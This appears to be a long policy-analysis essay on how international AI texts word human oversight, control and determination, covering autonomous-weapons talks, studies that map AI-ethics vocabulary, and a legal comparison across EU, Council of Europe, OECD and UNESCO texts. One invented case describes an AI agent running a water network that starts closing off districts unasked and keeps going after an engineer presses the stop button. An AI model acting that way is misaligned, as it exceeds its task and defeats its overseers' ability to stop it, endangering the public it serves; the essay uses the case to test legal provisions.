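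By September 2025, a group of government experts was working on a draft that instead used "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Delegations spent part of the session debating what the new term meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The new phrase replaces one open adjective with another and adds a second noun. It is easier for armed forces to accept because it explicitly allows the degree of control to vary. A ship's missile defences, which have seconds to react, might need less human involvement than a drone over a city.

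The draft did become more detailed. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) described a paragraph that required human judgement and control, with specific measures listed under four headings. Another paragraph required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

Much of this was removed within weeks. The Washington Post reported on 26 September that the United States and Russia got several safeguards taken out during about 15 hours of closed talks at the group's final session. Citing the Post, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA lists these as the requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably", a provision on ethical considerations, and a human check of targets that AI had identified. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it reviewed, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical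 safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), so the evidence for this case includes both drafts and accounts of the talks.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report didn't fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

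The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' draft of that December, described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The adopted report changed this to a combination "operating together". The Chair told delegates that the meaning was essentially the same, and that the new wording avoided "terminology that may be understood differently by different delegations".

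Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Engineers integrate a launcher with its missile because the missile can't fire without it. But a distant sensor might "operate together" with a weapon for one attack and have no connection to it the next day. Under the new wording, it isn't always possible to tell in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon. Sari points out that states might then have to legally review equipment that isn't a weapon. Lawyers already disagree about what the new wording means, although it replaced a phrase that delegations also interpreted differently.

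Shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye put its own reading on the record. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that the word "must" in the report only restated obligations that each state already had. Türkiye could therefore accept the text while maintaining that it changed nothing. Nobody at that meeting took the floor to dispute this reading.

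### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts' mandate was also open to more than one reading. In 2023, states asked them to formulate elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Instrument" could mean either a treaty or a non-binding declaration. More than 70 states later supported the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, and in November 2026 the convention's review conference had to decide what should follow.

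According to Løvold's (2026) critical account of the week, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The wording then changed as follows.

| Point in the conference | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "negotiate" | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
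| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

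A mandate to "elaborate" something can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the mandate for the weapons talks refers only to "an instrument". Governments that want a treaty can therefore claim the talks will lead to one, while those that don't can claim they won't. Each side can also veto the other's version.

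### Why leave a phrase open?

Crootof argued that the imprecision of "meaningful human control" might be its strength. International law depends on the consent of states, which often find it easier to agree on a principle first and work out its content later. Governments agreed that everyone has a right to life, for instance, while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. Open wording also suits new technology, because a detailed rule may not cover the machines that people end up building.

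The law of war already contains such rules. It forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could use them in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Campaigners argued that this rule already prohibited anti-personnel landmines. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently unlawful. The rule gave both sides a test to argue about, though it didn't settle the dispute. Crootof expected states to work out what "meaningful human control" means in a similar way, as they applied it in legal reviews of new weapons.

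This argument has a limit, the "floor" in the article's title. Existing law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Crootof would reject any reading of human control that undermined these protections. One group of experts had proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to call off an attack rapidly. Read strictly, this proposal would rule out many existing weapons, since a bullet can't be recalled once fired. It might also lead a commander to send a piloted bomber where a precision-guided missile would kill fewer bystanders.

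Adding detail to the phrase doesn't necessarily end the dispute either. If states agreed that control requires "informed" decisions by "properly trained" operators, they could still argue about how much information and training were enough.

### The case against

An open phrase lets each state keep its own reading and present the agreement as support for it. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, goes further and argues that the word "meaningful" has prevented agreement. Some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who wrote the targeting software years earlier. Holland Michel would prefer "mindful" human control, which requires the user to pay attention and make a deliberate judgement. For example, the weapon's controls might block an attack until the user had checked other sources for civilians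 nearby. That safeguard is concrete, but states could still disagree for years about what "mindful" means.

Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, is more concerned with how new terms affect existing law. States change their legal obligations by agreeing to a treaty, or through consistent practice that they accept as law. A new term adopted without either can create a parallel standard, and if that standard is weaker, governments may start to measure themselves against it. Kgomosotho's main example is "bias mitigation". Human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, not just reduce it. Suppose a border agency's face-recognition system wrongly flags 10% of one ethnic group and 1% of another, and an update cuts the first figure to 4%. The agency has mitigated the bias and might report a success, but the system still treats the two groups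 unequally.

Kgomosotho thinks every new term should be debated the way "meaningful human control" was. Many states adopted the phrase, others sharply disagreed, and they argued about its legal effect for years. The danger is greatest for words that nobody disputes. On that view, "human-centric" deserves more suspicion than "meaningful human control", because governments have accepted it with much less examination.

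### What happened to the open phrases?

Crootof's prediction was partly right. In the ten years after the article appeared, the weapons talks moved from a slogan to a draft that set out specific measures for human judgement and control, and dozens of states were ready to turn it into law. The talks might have ended in 2014 if the phrase had been narrower.

But states agreed to fill in the content by consensus, so governments that disliked it could remove it. The United States and Russia removed the human check of targets, and Türkiye put on record that the remaining text created no new standard. In November, governments still disagreed about the substance and left open even whether the result would be binding. So far, the weapons talks support the warning that each state will keep its own reading.

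The civil texts offer little evidence that open wording gains a definite meaning after adoption. UNESCO's negotiators narrowed an open sentence on responsibility, but they did so before adoption. The OECD replaced "human determination" without ever defining it, and participants in the UN dialogue have not yet agreed on what "robust human oversight" means.

Governments can revise their own readings without anyone else's agreement. The Pentagon's 2023 rules on autonomous weapons also relied on human judgement. In June 2026, according to InternetUA, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days. The Pentagon had not published it by the end of September.

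## How have analysts mapped the vocabulary, and what did they find?

Since 2019, researchers have tried to map the growing number of AI texts by counting the documents that mention a principle, counting words or, in a few cases, tagging each paragraph. They must first decide which phrases to group together. A study that groups "human oversight" with "human determination" can't show a difference between them, however many documents it covers.

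### The early maps

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, manually sorted 84 AI ethics guidelines from companies, research institutions and public bodies into 11 themes. Transparency appeared in 87% of the documents, "freedom and autonomy" in 40% and dignity in 15%, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. None of the 11 themes was oversight or control, so the scheme had no obvious place for a guideline that a person should check every decision.

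Jobin and colleagues found that the documents they reviewed converged on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy) but differed substantially on what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to implement them. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) cites later work in which the consensus broke down once people tried to turn the principles into workable tools.

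A year later, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) made human control a separate theme in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, which grouped 47 principles from 36 documents into eight themes. The theme, "human control of technology", appeared in 69% of the documents and covers three principles: human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of them, and a general category for other statements about human control.

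A right to review would let a loan applicant ask a person to reconsider a refusal, while a right to opt out would let the applicant avoid the software altogether. A general statement that AI should remain under human control might give the applicant nothing. Fjeld and colleagues examined these principles separately and noted differences in interpretation, but the 69% figure doesn't indicate which kind of control a document promised.

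### Qiu and Cheng's word counts

Qiu and Cheng published the most detailed study of the wording in April 2026. They started from Global Partners Digital's catalogue of AI initiatives, kept the formal documents that link specific actors to established norms, and added important rules issued up to 2024. Most of the resulting 47 documents are soft law or industry standards. The rest include two AI conventions and some national laws.

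They then used a program called AntConc to compare the documents with a large collection of general American English. A word has high "keyness" if it is much more common in the AI texts than in the general collection. "Human" appeared 1,686 times, and only words for AI itself had higher keyness.

To find out what "human" meant in these documents, Qiu and Cheng looked at the words around it and went back to the passages where it occurred. They found two clusters of meaning:

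- **People's relation to AI.** Here "human" appears near "loop", "oversight" and "autonomy", and in phrases such as "human agency" and "human intervention". The loop terms, which roughly a quarter of the documents use, belong here.
- **Human values.** Here it appears with "rights", "dignity", "freedoms" and "well-being". International human rights law comes up in 33 of the 47 documents, or 70%.

Qiu and Cheng note that the documents use "human rights" to mean both a set of values and the law itself, and usually connect the two.

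Qiu and Cheng were less impressed by what the documents require of overseers. Most describe oversight in general terms, without detailed scenarios or a clear hierarchy of rules. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, for instance, let the degree of oversight vary with the application and its risks, and give organisations a self-assessment questionnaire. Qiu and Cheng expect this to produce different standards in practice. They see binding law as the way to a more stable consensus and cite the Council of Europe's treaty as an example. The treaty is an awkward example, because its negotiators agreed on a binding text only after removing human review from it.

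The figure of 1,686 includes every "human" in "human rights", so a sentence about privacy can add to the total even if it has nothing to do with who controls a machine. Qiu and Cheng chose "human-centric" as the label for everything around the word "human", so the category's high rank doesn't show that drafters often wrote "human-centric". The rank also has no bearing on the complaint that the phrase lacks a definition.

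The results also depend on what the AI texts are compared with. "Ensure", "framework" and "stakeholders" also came out as keywords, as they probably would in an international text on fisheries. General English is a good baseline for showing how official language differs from other language, but comparing AI texts with international texts on other technologies would help show what is distinctive about them.

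### Has safety overtaken transparency?

Qiu and Cheng also ranked the principles by how often the related words appear. Safety came first, followed by human-centricity and fairness, while transparency was ninth out of ten. They call the prominence of safety one of their most striking findings and suggest that a new global consensus has formed around it.

The ranking is weak evidence for such a consensus, though one may well exist. Jobin's percentages are shares of documents, while Qiu and Cheng ranked principles by number of words. If every government mentioned transparency once and safety twenty times, the two would tie for first place by share of documents, but transparency would rank far behind safety by number of words.

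The safety total also depends on its nine search terms, which together appear 2,410 times and include "security", "protection" and "integrity". Qiu and Cheng report that the words most closely associated with "protection" are "data", "privacy", "personal" and "consumer", and that "security" is most closely associated with "national". So a clause on data protection counts towards safety, although the ranking has a separate category for privacy. A clause on national security counts too, even if it doesn't concern whether an AI system works safely.

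### Agreement by noun

Qiu and Cheng start from the same search terms and argue that nouns bring easy agreement and weak enforcement. Drawing on the linguist Theo van Leeuwen, they argue that replacing a verb with a noun turns something people do into something that simply exists. Delegates who read "Companies must protect data" may ask which companies, which data and at whose expense. They can all accept "Data protection is essential", even if they would disagree about the answers, because it doesn't raise those questions.

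The disagreement comes back when somebody has to apply the text and each organisation works out for itself who should do what.

The mechanism is believable, and "human oversight" looks like a good example. But Qiu and Cheng based the argument on how much more often "protection" and "prevention" appear than "protect" and "prevent", and they reported no comparison of "oversight" with "oversee". "Data protection" is also the name of a branch of law, so "protection" would be common even in a text full of precise duties. "Control" is both a noun and a verb, so a simple word count doesn't separate the two.

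Using a noun does not always weaken a clause. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act also uses "oversight" as a noun, but it still sets out what deployers must do.

### Do technical standards contradict human control?

Qiu and Cheng see a significant tension between calls for human control and the way engineers define autonomous systems. They cite a recommended practice from the IEEE, an international engineering association, on how such systems affect well-being. It describes an intelligent system as one that can carry out a task "with or without limited human intervention" and make decisions by independent inference. They think this description conflicts directly with the demand for control, probably because of a deeper conflict between developing AI and keeping it safe.

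*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports a similar "human oversight paradox", in which rules require human control of systems that by nature act autonomously.

The contradiction is only partial, because the IEEE's definition covers what a system is able to do and leaves open what people may do to it. A modern lift carries passengers without an operator but still has an emergency stop. Similarly, people can monitor an AI agent that can work alone, or strictly limit what it may do without permission.

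A real conflict arises if people must make every decision themselves, because a system's ability to decide independently is of little use when it has to wait for approval at each step. The IEEE's definition is therefore compatible with a human on the loop, but much less so with a human in the loop. Qiu and Cheng describe both arrangements, but they present the conflict as one with "control" in general, which makes it look broader than it is.

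### Forty themes and no oversight

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, goes beyond the usual American, Chinese and European texts. It covers 327 policy documents and press releases, dated 2015 to 2024, from the G20, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. A large language model did the initial coding, and the researchers then checked quotations and developed the themes by hand.

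The charts cover 40 themes. One is AI and tourism, but none is human oversight or human control. The omission may partly reflect the documents, many of which deal with trade, skills and digital development. Still, the charts don't show how often these bodies promise human oversight.

The subject does come up in the text, under other headings. Turobov and colleagues quote an APEC report which says policymakers must ensure that the use of AI "remains human-centric" and think carefully about AI-assisted decisions. They present this as APEC's way of achieving *transparency*, describe the method as "human oversight", and add that human decision-makers keep ultimate authority. APEC's sentence only asks policymakers to deliberate. In this short passage, Turobov and colleagues treat "human-centric", oversight, final authority and transparency as more or less the same thing.

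Turobov and colleagues would probably say that the labels don't matter much. They mainly argue that different rules can be *functionally equivalent*, achieving similar outcomes by different means, and that diplomats should compare what rules do instead of demanding identical ones. They see the G20's "human-centered approach" as a useful minimum that leaves room for European regulation, American markets and Chinese state co-ordination.

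This is a serious challenge to any comparison of wording, because if an annual audit and an official with a stop button protect people equally well, it hardly matters which one a text calls "oversight". But that equivalence has to be shown. Turobov and colleagues compare what the documents promise and mostly infer similar outcomes from those promises. In the eviction example, an annual audit would not replace a person who looks at the tenant's file.

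### A shared phrase on Reddit?

*Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines what people meant by control in two new communities on the discussion site Reddit. One was about OpenClaw, software for running AI agents on one's own machine, and the other was about Moltbook, a social network where agents post and humans mainly watch. The study covers 698 threads from 30 January 2026, when both communities became active, to 6 February.

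Shi and DiFranzo conclude that "human control" was central to both communities but meant different things in each. For OpenClaw users, it was about permissions, resource limits and the ability to undo what an agent had done. In the Moltbook forum, it was about trust, identity and who was responsible for an agent's words. These concerns call for different measures, such as permission settings to stop an agent from deleting the wrong files and labels to tell readers whether a machine wrote a post.

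The method supports only part of this result, although the result fits what happened to the phrase among governments. A topic model, a program that groups words which tend to occur together, sorted the threads into three topics. A single analyst then gave each topic a theme, such as "Human Control/Oversight" or "Reliability/Execution Risk". The topics' top words include "agent", "question" and "thanks", but not "control" or "oversight". The study therefore doesn't establish that members of the two forums used the phrase.

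The figures also fit poorly with the interpretation. Shi and DiFranzo describe reliability as a concern of the OpenClaw users, yet the model put only about 11% of the OpenClaw threads under reliability and execution risk, compared with 79% of the Moltbook threads. The statistics do show clearly that the two forums differed in topic. The distance between them was 0.418, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of topics) to 1 (no overlap). To learn what people meant by "human control", a researcher would have to collect the sentences that contain the phrase and ask at least two people to classify them independently.

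### What the groupings hide

| Study | What it counts | Where human control goes | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | Documents that mention a theme | No theme of its own | Whether anyone should watch or stop a system |
| Fjeld and colleagues | Documents that mention a theme | "Human control of technology" | Whether people get a review, an exit or neither |
| Qiu and Cheng | Words | "Human-centric" | How much of the total is about rights |
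| Turobov and colleagues | Mentions of a theme | No theme of its own | How often the terms occur |
| Shi and DiFranzo | Threads on a topic | A label added by an analyst | Whether members used the words |

A broad category is reasonable for studying whether governments care about human control in some form, but it can't show which form they chose.

How analysts group provisions can also change their results, even when no law has changed. For *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) tagged every provision in 11 AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions and matched the tags to the OECD's principles. They had to redo the matching when the OECD moved risk management from one principle to another in May 2024. Giardini and Fritz reported that accountability's share of the requirements in the same rulebooks rose by 8 percentage points to 32%, and by 16 points in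 Canada and the United States.

Their tagging is much finer than a list of principles. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (2024) shows that governments often pursue one principle through different requirements, and that even the same requirement differs in its details. But their *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* (2024) explains that the tags are meant to give one name to similar things that legal traditions name differently. This makes sense for a company that has to comply with seven sets of rules, but it removes the differences in wording that a study of vocabulary needs as evidence.

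Leaving out a text can also distort the results. Qiu and Cheng excluded the EU's AI Act because it was too long to compare fairly with the other documents, and relied on other EU texts to represent Europe. Their reason is sound, since one very long law could outweigh dozens of short declarations in a raw count. But the Act also spells out what an overseer must be able to do in more detail than any other text, so excluding it partly explains the finding that documents describe oversight only in general terms.

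They could have kept the Act and counted how often each term appears per thousand words, or given each document equal weight. Nizza (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, used computational methods to compare the Act with recent American executive orders, so the Act's length does not prevent this kind of analysis.

Even a perfect count would not show whether a text imposes a duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records the legal force of rules in four areas, including evaluation and incident reporting. Japan and Kenya have general AI instruments that cover all four areas, but none of these instruments is hard law. Checking only whether each area was mentioned would give both countries the top score.

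### Coding the clauses instead

Political scientists already have a method for analysing duties directly. In 1995 Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed the Institutional Grammar, which breaks a rule into standard parts. *IG Parser* (2025) demonstrates it on the traffic rule that drivers must stop their vehicle at the line when the light is red. The actor is "drivers", the verb of obligation "must", the action stopping, the object the vehicle, and the trigger the red light. An optional last part, the "or else", states what happens to those who disobey. Under the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), a rule without a stated trigger applies by default "under all conditions".

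These parts correspond closely to the questions about actor, verb, action and trigger that help turn a noun into a duty. Two clauses show what the coding would add. The Bletchley Declaration includes "appropriate human oversight" in a list of issues that need attention. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight of high-risk systems to competent people or face fines. A word count scores the two phrases equally, but a coder would find an actor, a strong verb, a trigger and a penalty in Article 26 and none of these in Bletchley's list.

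With enough clauses coded this way, researchers could check whether "control" appears with weaker verbs than "oversight", or whether drafters use "determination" for irreversible decisions. They could also properly test Qiu and Cheng's argument that nouns weaken enforcement. If it is right, clauses built around "oversight" should name an actor less often than clauses built around "oversee".

Researchers have done much of this for a single law. Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*, had a language model extract 729 obligations from the AI Act and identify, among other things, who must act, what they must do and under which conditions. Five experts checked a subset and found that the model had correctly identified who must act more than 99% of the time. Of the 729 obligations, 136 fall on the European Commission, even though the Act is known as a burden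 on companies.

Other studies cover several texts but address different questions. *MAIR* (2021) used parts of the Institutional Grammar to study explainability in AI regulations. Sloane and Wüllhorst's *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* analysed the transparency requirements in 129 regulations. Lane's *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2022) assessed how clearly 99 initiatives explain what is expected of states and businesses under human rights law, and found that businesses in particular need more clarity. Nobody appears to have published a clause-by-clause coding of human oversight, agency, control and determination across the international texts.

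Identifying duties in the AI Act would take some judgment because "shall" doesn't always impose one, as *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) points out. Galli and colleagues had to filter out sentences such as the one on who sits on the Act's advisory board. They also distinguish duties to *do* something from requirements that a thing *be* a certain way, such as the opening rule of Article 14 on how high-risk systems must be designed.

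Clauses that name no actor are harder to code. Galli and colleagues treat the addressee as optional, since a reader can usually infer it from context. The OECD's clause on shutting down dangerous systems names nobody, and a coder might fill in "AI actors". That would hide the omission the study was supposed to measure, so the coder should write "none named" and record any inference separately. The coder would also need a column for whether the text is binding, since voluntary texts contain "shall" too.

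## Does the choice of word change what must be done?

Coding every clause would take a research team, so this section applies six texts to two invented cases and checks who, if anyone, each text requires to act. To make each text as likely as possible to require action, both cases are set in 2028, on the assumption that the EU AI Act's duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III apply and the Council of Europe's treaty is in force. The country is an EU member that has endorsed the OECD and UNESCO recommendations. Its minister also attended the 2026 Shanghai conference, whose closing statement promised to keep AI "always" under human control.

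### A refused benefit

A welfare office refuses a man's claim for a disability allowance. An AI system had rated the claim as weak, and an official confirmed the refusal in under a minute. The man wants a person to read his medical file and make a new decision.

The AI Act treats decisions about public benefits as a high-risk use. The provider must therefore build the system so that the official can disregard its rating, and the welfare office must assign someone competent to do so. The office must also tell the claimant that it used the system. Article 27 requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it (Council of the European Union, 2024, German text). The assessment must describe the human oversight measures and complaint arrangements, and the office must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that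 enforces the Act. The claimant can complain to that authority under Article 85 and ask for an explanation of the system's role under Article 86.

None of this entitles him to a new decision. If the provider and the office have done everything the Act requires, the refusal stands. If they haven't, the authority can act against them, but each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

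The Act does limit automated decisions more strictly in one place, Article 26, which covers police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect. They generally need authorisation within 48 hours from a court, or from an authority whose decision a court can review. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. They also may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the system's output alone. This provision protects a suspect better than Article 14 protects the claimant, without using the words "human oversight", "human control" or "human determination".

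The GDPR may help him more. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the official's click seems to take the refusal outside it. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. If the official spent less than a minute on the file, the claimant could argue that his case is similar.

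Under the Council of Europe's treaty, the duties fall on the state. Article 14, on remedies, requires it to ensure that people can get enough relevant information about the system to contest a decision that the system "substantially informed", and that they can complain to a competent authority. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the information must be clear enough to use in proceedings, and public interest organisations may also be able to complain in some situations. But each government defines "substantially informed" for itself, and could argue that the official made the decision.

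Article 15 then keeps existing appeals available. The claimant can probably get a judge to look at his case, mainly because the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied that right to many disputes over welfare benefits.

Under the OECD's Recommendation, AI actors should give people adversely affected by a system the information they need to challenge its output. The welfare office is an AI actor because it operates the system. The clause doesn't require anyone to answer the challenge.

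UNESCO's text comes closest to what the claimant wants, because it says he should be able to put his case to a staff member who can review and correct the decision. Its rule on "final human determination" probably doesn't help him, since the office can reverse the refusal by paying arrears. But UNESCO's member states apply the text voluntarily, so the office can decline to give him that review.

The Shanghai statement does not help him, because an official confirmed the refusal and the system was therefore under human control throughout. A preamble that calls AI "human-centric" does not help him either. The office could quote it in its own defence, because taxpayers' interests are also human interests.

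### An agent that doesn't stop

A water company uses an AI agent to keep the pressure in a city's mains within safe limits. One night the agent starts, unasked, to close off whole districts to save electricity. The engineer on duty presses the stop button, but the agent continues.

The agent is a safety component in the water supply, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The provider should have given the engineer a working stop function. Other articles set out what must happen once that function has failed. In the official French text from the European Union (2024), Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system immediately if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

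The water company must suspend use of the agent. If it has detected a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The system must record events automatically, and whoever controls the logs must normally keep them for at least six months. Investigators should therefore be able to reconstruct what happened that night.

The duty to suspend use depends on the company being able to do so. If the agent doesn't respond to the stop command, the engineers will have to cut its connection to the valves and run the network by hand. They need to have practised this, but Article 14 doesn't include practice in its list of abilities.

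A small change in the facts would remove most of these duties. Suppose the company had bought the agent to order spare parts, and the agent had begun operating the valves on its own. The Act would probably not have treated it as high-risk, because that depends largely on the purpose the provider intended. Article 25 makes a company answerable as a provider if the company changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. An agent that takes on a new task by itself doesn't fit that rule well, since no company has changed anything.

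Under the Council of Europe's treaty, each state must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. Article 16 also requires it to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, states should consider a ban only where the risk is unacceptable, and should provide for a review so that they can lift it later.

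The treaty's drafters anticipated the agent's failure in paragraph 103, which mentions constraints that a system cannot override. But that sentence is part of the commentary on procedural safeguards, so it concerns people whose rights an AI decision affects, who might include a household without water. The sentence would have helped the engineer more in an article about safety.

The OECD's clause on overriding, repairing or safely decommissioning a dangerous system fits the case best, but it doesn't specify who should provide the means of doing so. Under UNESCO's text, it should always be possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. Governments therefore agreed that someone should be answerable for what the agent does overnight, but not that anyone must be able to stop it at the time. The Shanghai promise is now relevant, but the engineers can still disconnect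 the valves, so the government could argue that the agent never left human control.

### The results

| Text | Refused benefit | Agent that doesn't stop | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider must let the official disregard the rating; the office must assign someone competent and inform the claimant | The provider must supply a stop function, and correct, disable or recall the agent; the company must suspend use and report | National authorities, with fines (for public bodies, only as far as the state allows) |
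| Council of Europe treaty | The state must ensure access to information, a way to complain and existing appeals | The state must ensure oversight and risk management, and assess the need for a ban | National bodies and, where national law allows, courts |
| OECD Recommendation | The office should provide information for a challenge | Means to override or decommission the agent should exist; no duty-bearer named | Nobody |
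| UNESCO Recommendation | A staff member should be able to review and correct the refusal | Governments should ensure that somebody is answerable | Nobody |
| Pledge of human control (Shanghai, 2026) | Nothing | "We" should keep the agent under human control | Nobody |
| Human-centric preamble (General Assembly, 2024) | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |

Other governments could do little to enforce the Council of Europe's treaty. States that disagree about it must seek a peaceful settlement by negotiation or other means of their choice, and the treaty sets no procedure for this. Each party should report on how it has implemented the treaty within two years of joining and periodically after that. The claimant can't start either process.

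The OECD reviews how governments are implementing its Recommendation and reports to its council. These reports may embarrass a government, but they won't lead to an individual's claim for an allowance being reopened.

### Does each word carry its own theory of risk?

Each term could be matched with a different danger: "oversight" with machines that make mistakes, "determination" with decisions that nobody answers for, "agency" with manipulation, "control" with systems that escape, and "human-centric" with builders who have bad aims. If this matching were correct, a government that accepted only one of the words would have dealt with only one of the dangers.

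Drafters sometimes gave separate reasons for separate clauses. The OECD linked "agency and oversight" to misuse, and its new clause on overriding systems to loss of control. The Council of Europe's drafters linked autonomy to imitation and manipulation. Their footnote also mentions a "link" between human oversight, determination and agency, which suggests that they saw these as three separate concepts.

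But these were reasons for whole clauses, and the words inside them often don't match. The OECD's clause about losing control doesn't contain the word "control". UNESCO's section on "oversight and determination" deals with ceding control. Its privacy paragraph calls privacy essential to "human autonomy and human agency", so the danger to agency there comes from the misuse of personal data. The Council of Europe's drafters, however, were worried about chatbots that imitate people.

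Testing the theory properly would require changing only the noun in a clause. Negotiators rarely do this because they usually rewrite other parts of the clause at the same time, but translators do it whenever the target language has no exact equivalent for the noun.

### One clause in several languages

The headings below are supposed to mean the same thing in every language.

| Heading | English | French | Spanish | German |
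|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight | Contrôle humain | Supervisión humana | Menschliche Aufsicht |
| Council of Europe treaty, Article 8 | Transparency and oversight | Transparence et contrôle | No authentic version | No authentic version |
| UNESCO, on human oversight | Human oversight and determination | Surveillance et décision humaines | Supervisión y decisión humanas | No official version |

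The French text of Article 14 requires systems to allow "un contrôle effectif" by people, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign "contrôle humain" to competent people. Two paragraphs later, Article 26 uses the same noun for a deployer's control over the data it feeds into the system. The French text therefore uses one noun for what the English text separates into "oversight" and "control".

By contrast, the Spanish text from the European Union (2024) uses *supervisión* in the heading of Article 14, but the article's first paragraph requires that people can effectively *vigilar* (watch) the system, and its fourth uses the same verb where the English has "monitor". Even AESIA, a Spanish authority, uses "Vigilancia Humana" instead of the official term in its Spanish guide to the article, while its English guide uses "Human Oversight".

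German lawyers use the term *menschliche Aufsicht*. For example, TU Dresden's *Neue Veröffentlichung "Menschliche Aufsicht in der KI-VO"* (2024) announces an article by Sven Hetmank and Philip Meinel on how clear Article 14's requirements are. *Aufsicht* is also part of *Aufsichtsbehörden*, the German name for data protection regulators, so it can refer to oversight by a person at a screen or by a public authority.

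The French treaty text is equally broad. The Council of Europe's French explanatory report translates the "effective oversight mechanisms" of Article 26, which are independent public bodies, as "mécanismes de contrôle effectifs".

A company that sells the same water agent in Lyon, Seville and Hamburg must guard against the same dangers and give the engineers the same five abilities in each city, although the headings use different nouns. The word *contrôle* in the French heading, for example, doesn't mean that French law requires a stronger stop button.

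UNESCO's French and Spanish headings translate "determination" as "decision", and the OECD's French text of 2019 also referred to a "final decision". French translations of "oversight" vary more, with *contrôle* in the AI Act and *surveillance* in UNESCO's heading. This difference in consistency suggests that "determination" has a firmer meaning than "oversight".

Translation also creates differences in the less prominent parts of Article 14, one of which could matter. The English text, on the European Commission's page, requires a stop function that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The French and Spanish texts require it to stop in a safe *manner*. If the water agent shuts down smoothly but leaves a hospital's supply valve closed, it has arguably stopped in a safe manner, but the network is not in a safe state.

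A smaller difference is that the overseer must be able to "override" an output in the English version, replace it (*remplacer*) in the French and invalidate it (*invalidar*) in the Spanish. An official who replaces the AI's rating can then award the allowance, but one who only invalidates it leaves the claim undecided. Under all three versions the official can also reverse the output, so the claimant would probably lose nothing.

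### Which version prevails?

Usually, no language version of a treaty prevails over the others. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, each language version that the parties have authenticated has equal authority unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one prevails. Lawyers must presume that the terms mean the same in every version. If a comparison reveals a difference, they first apply the ordinary rules of interpretation. If the difference remains, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

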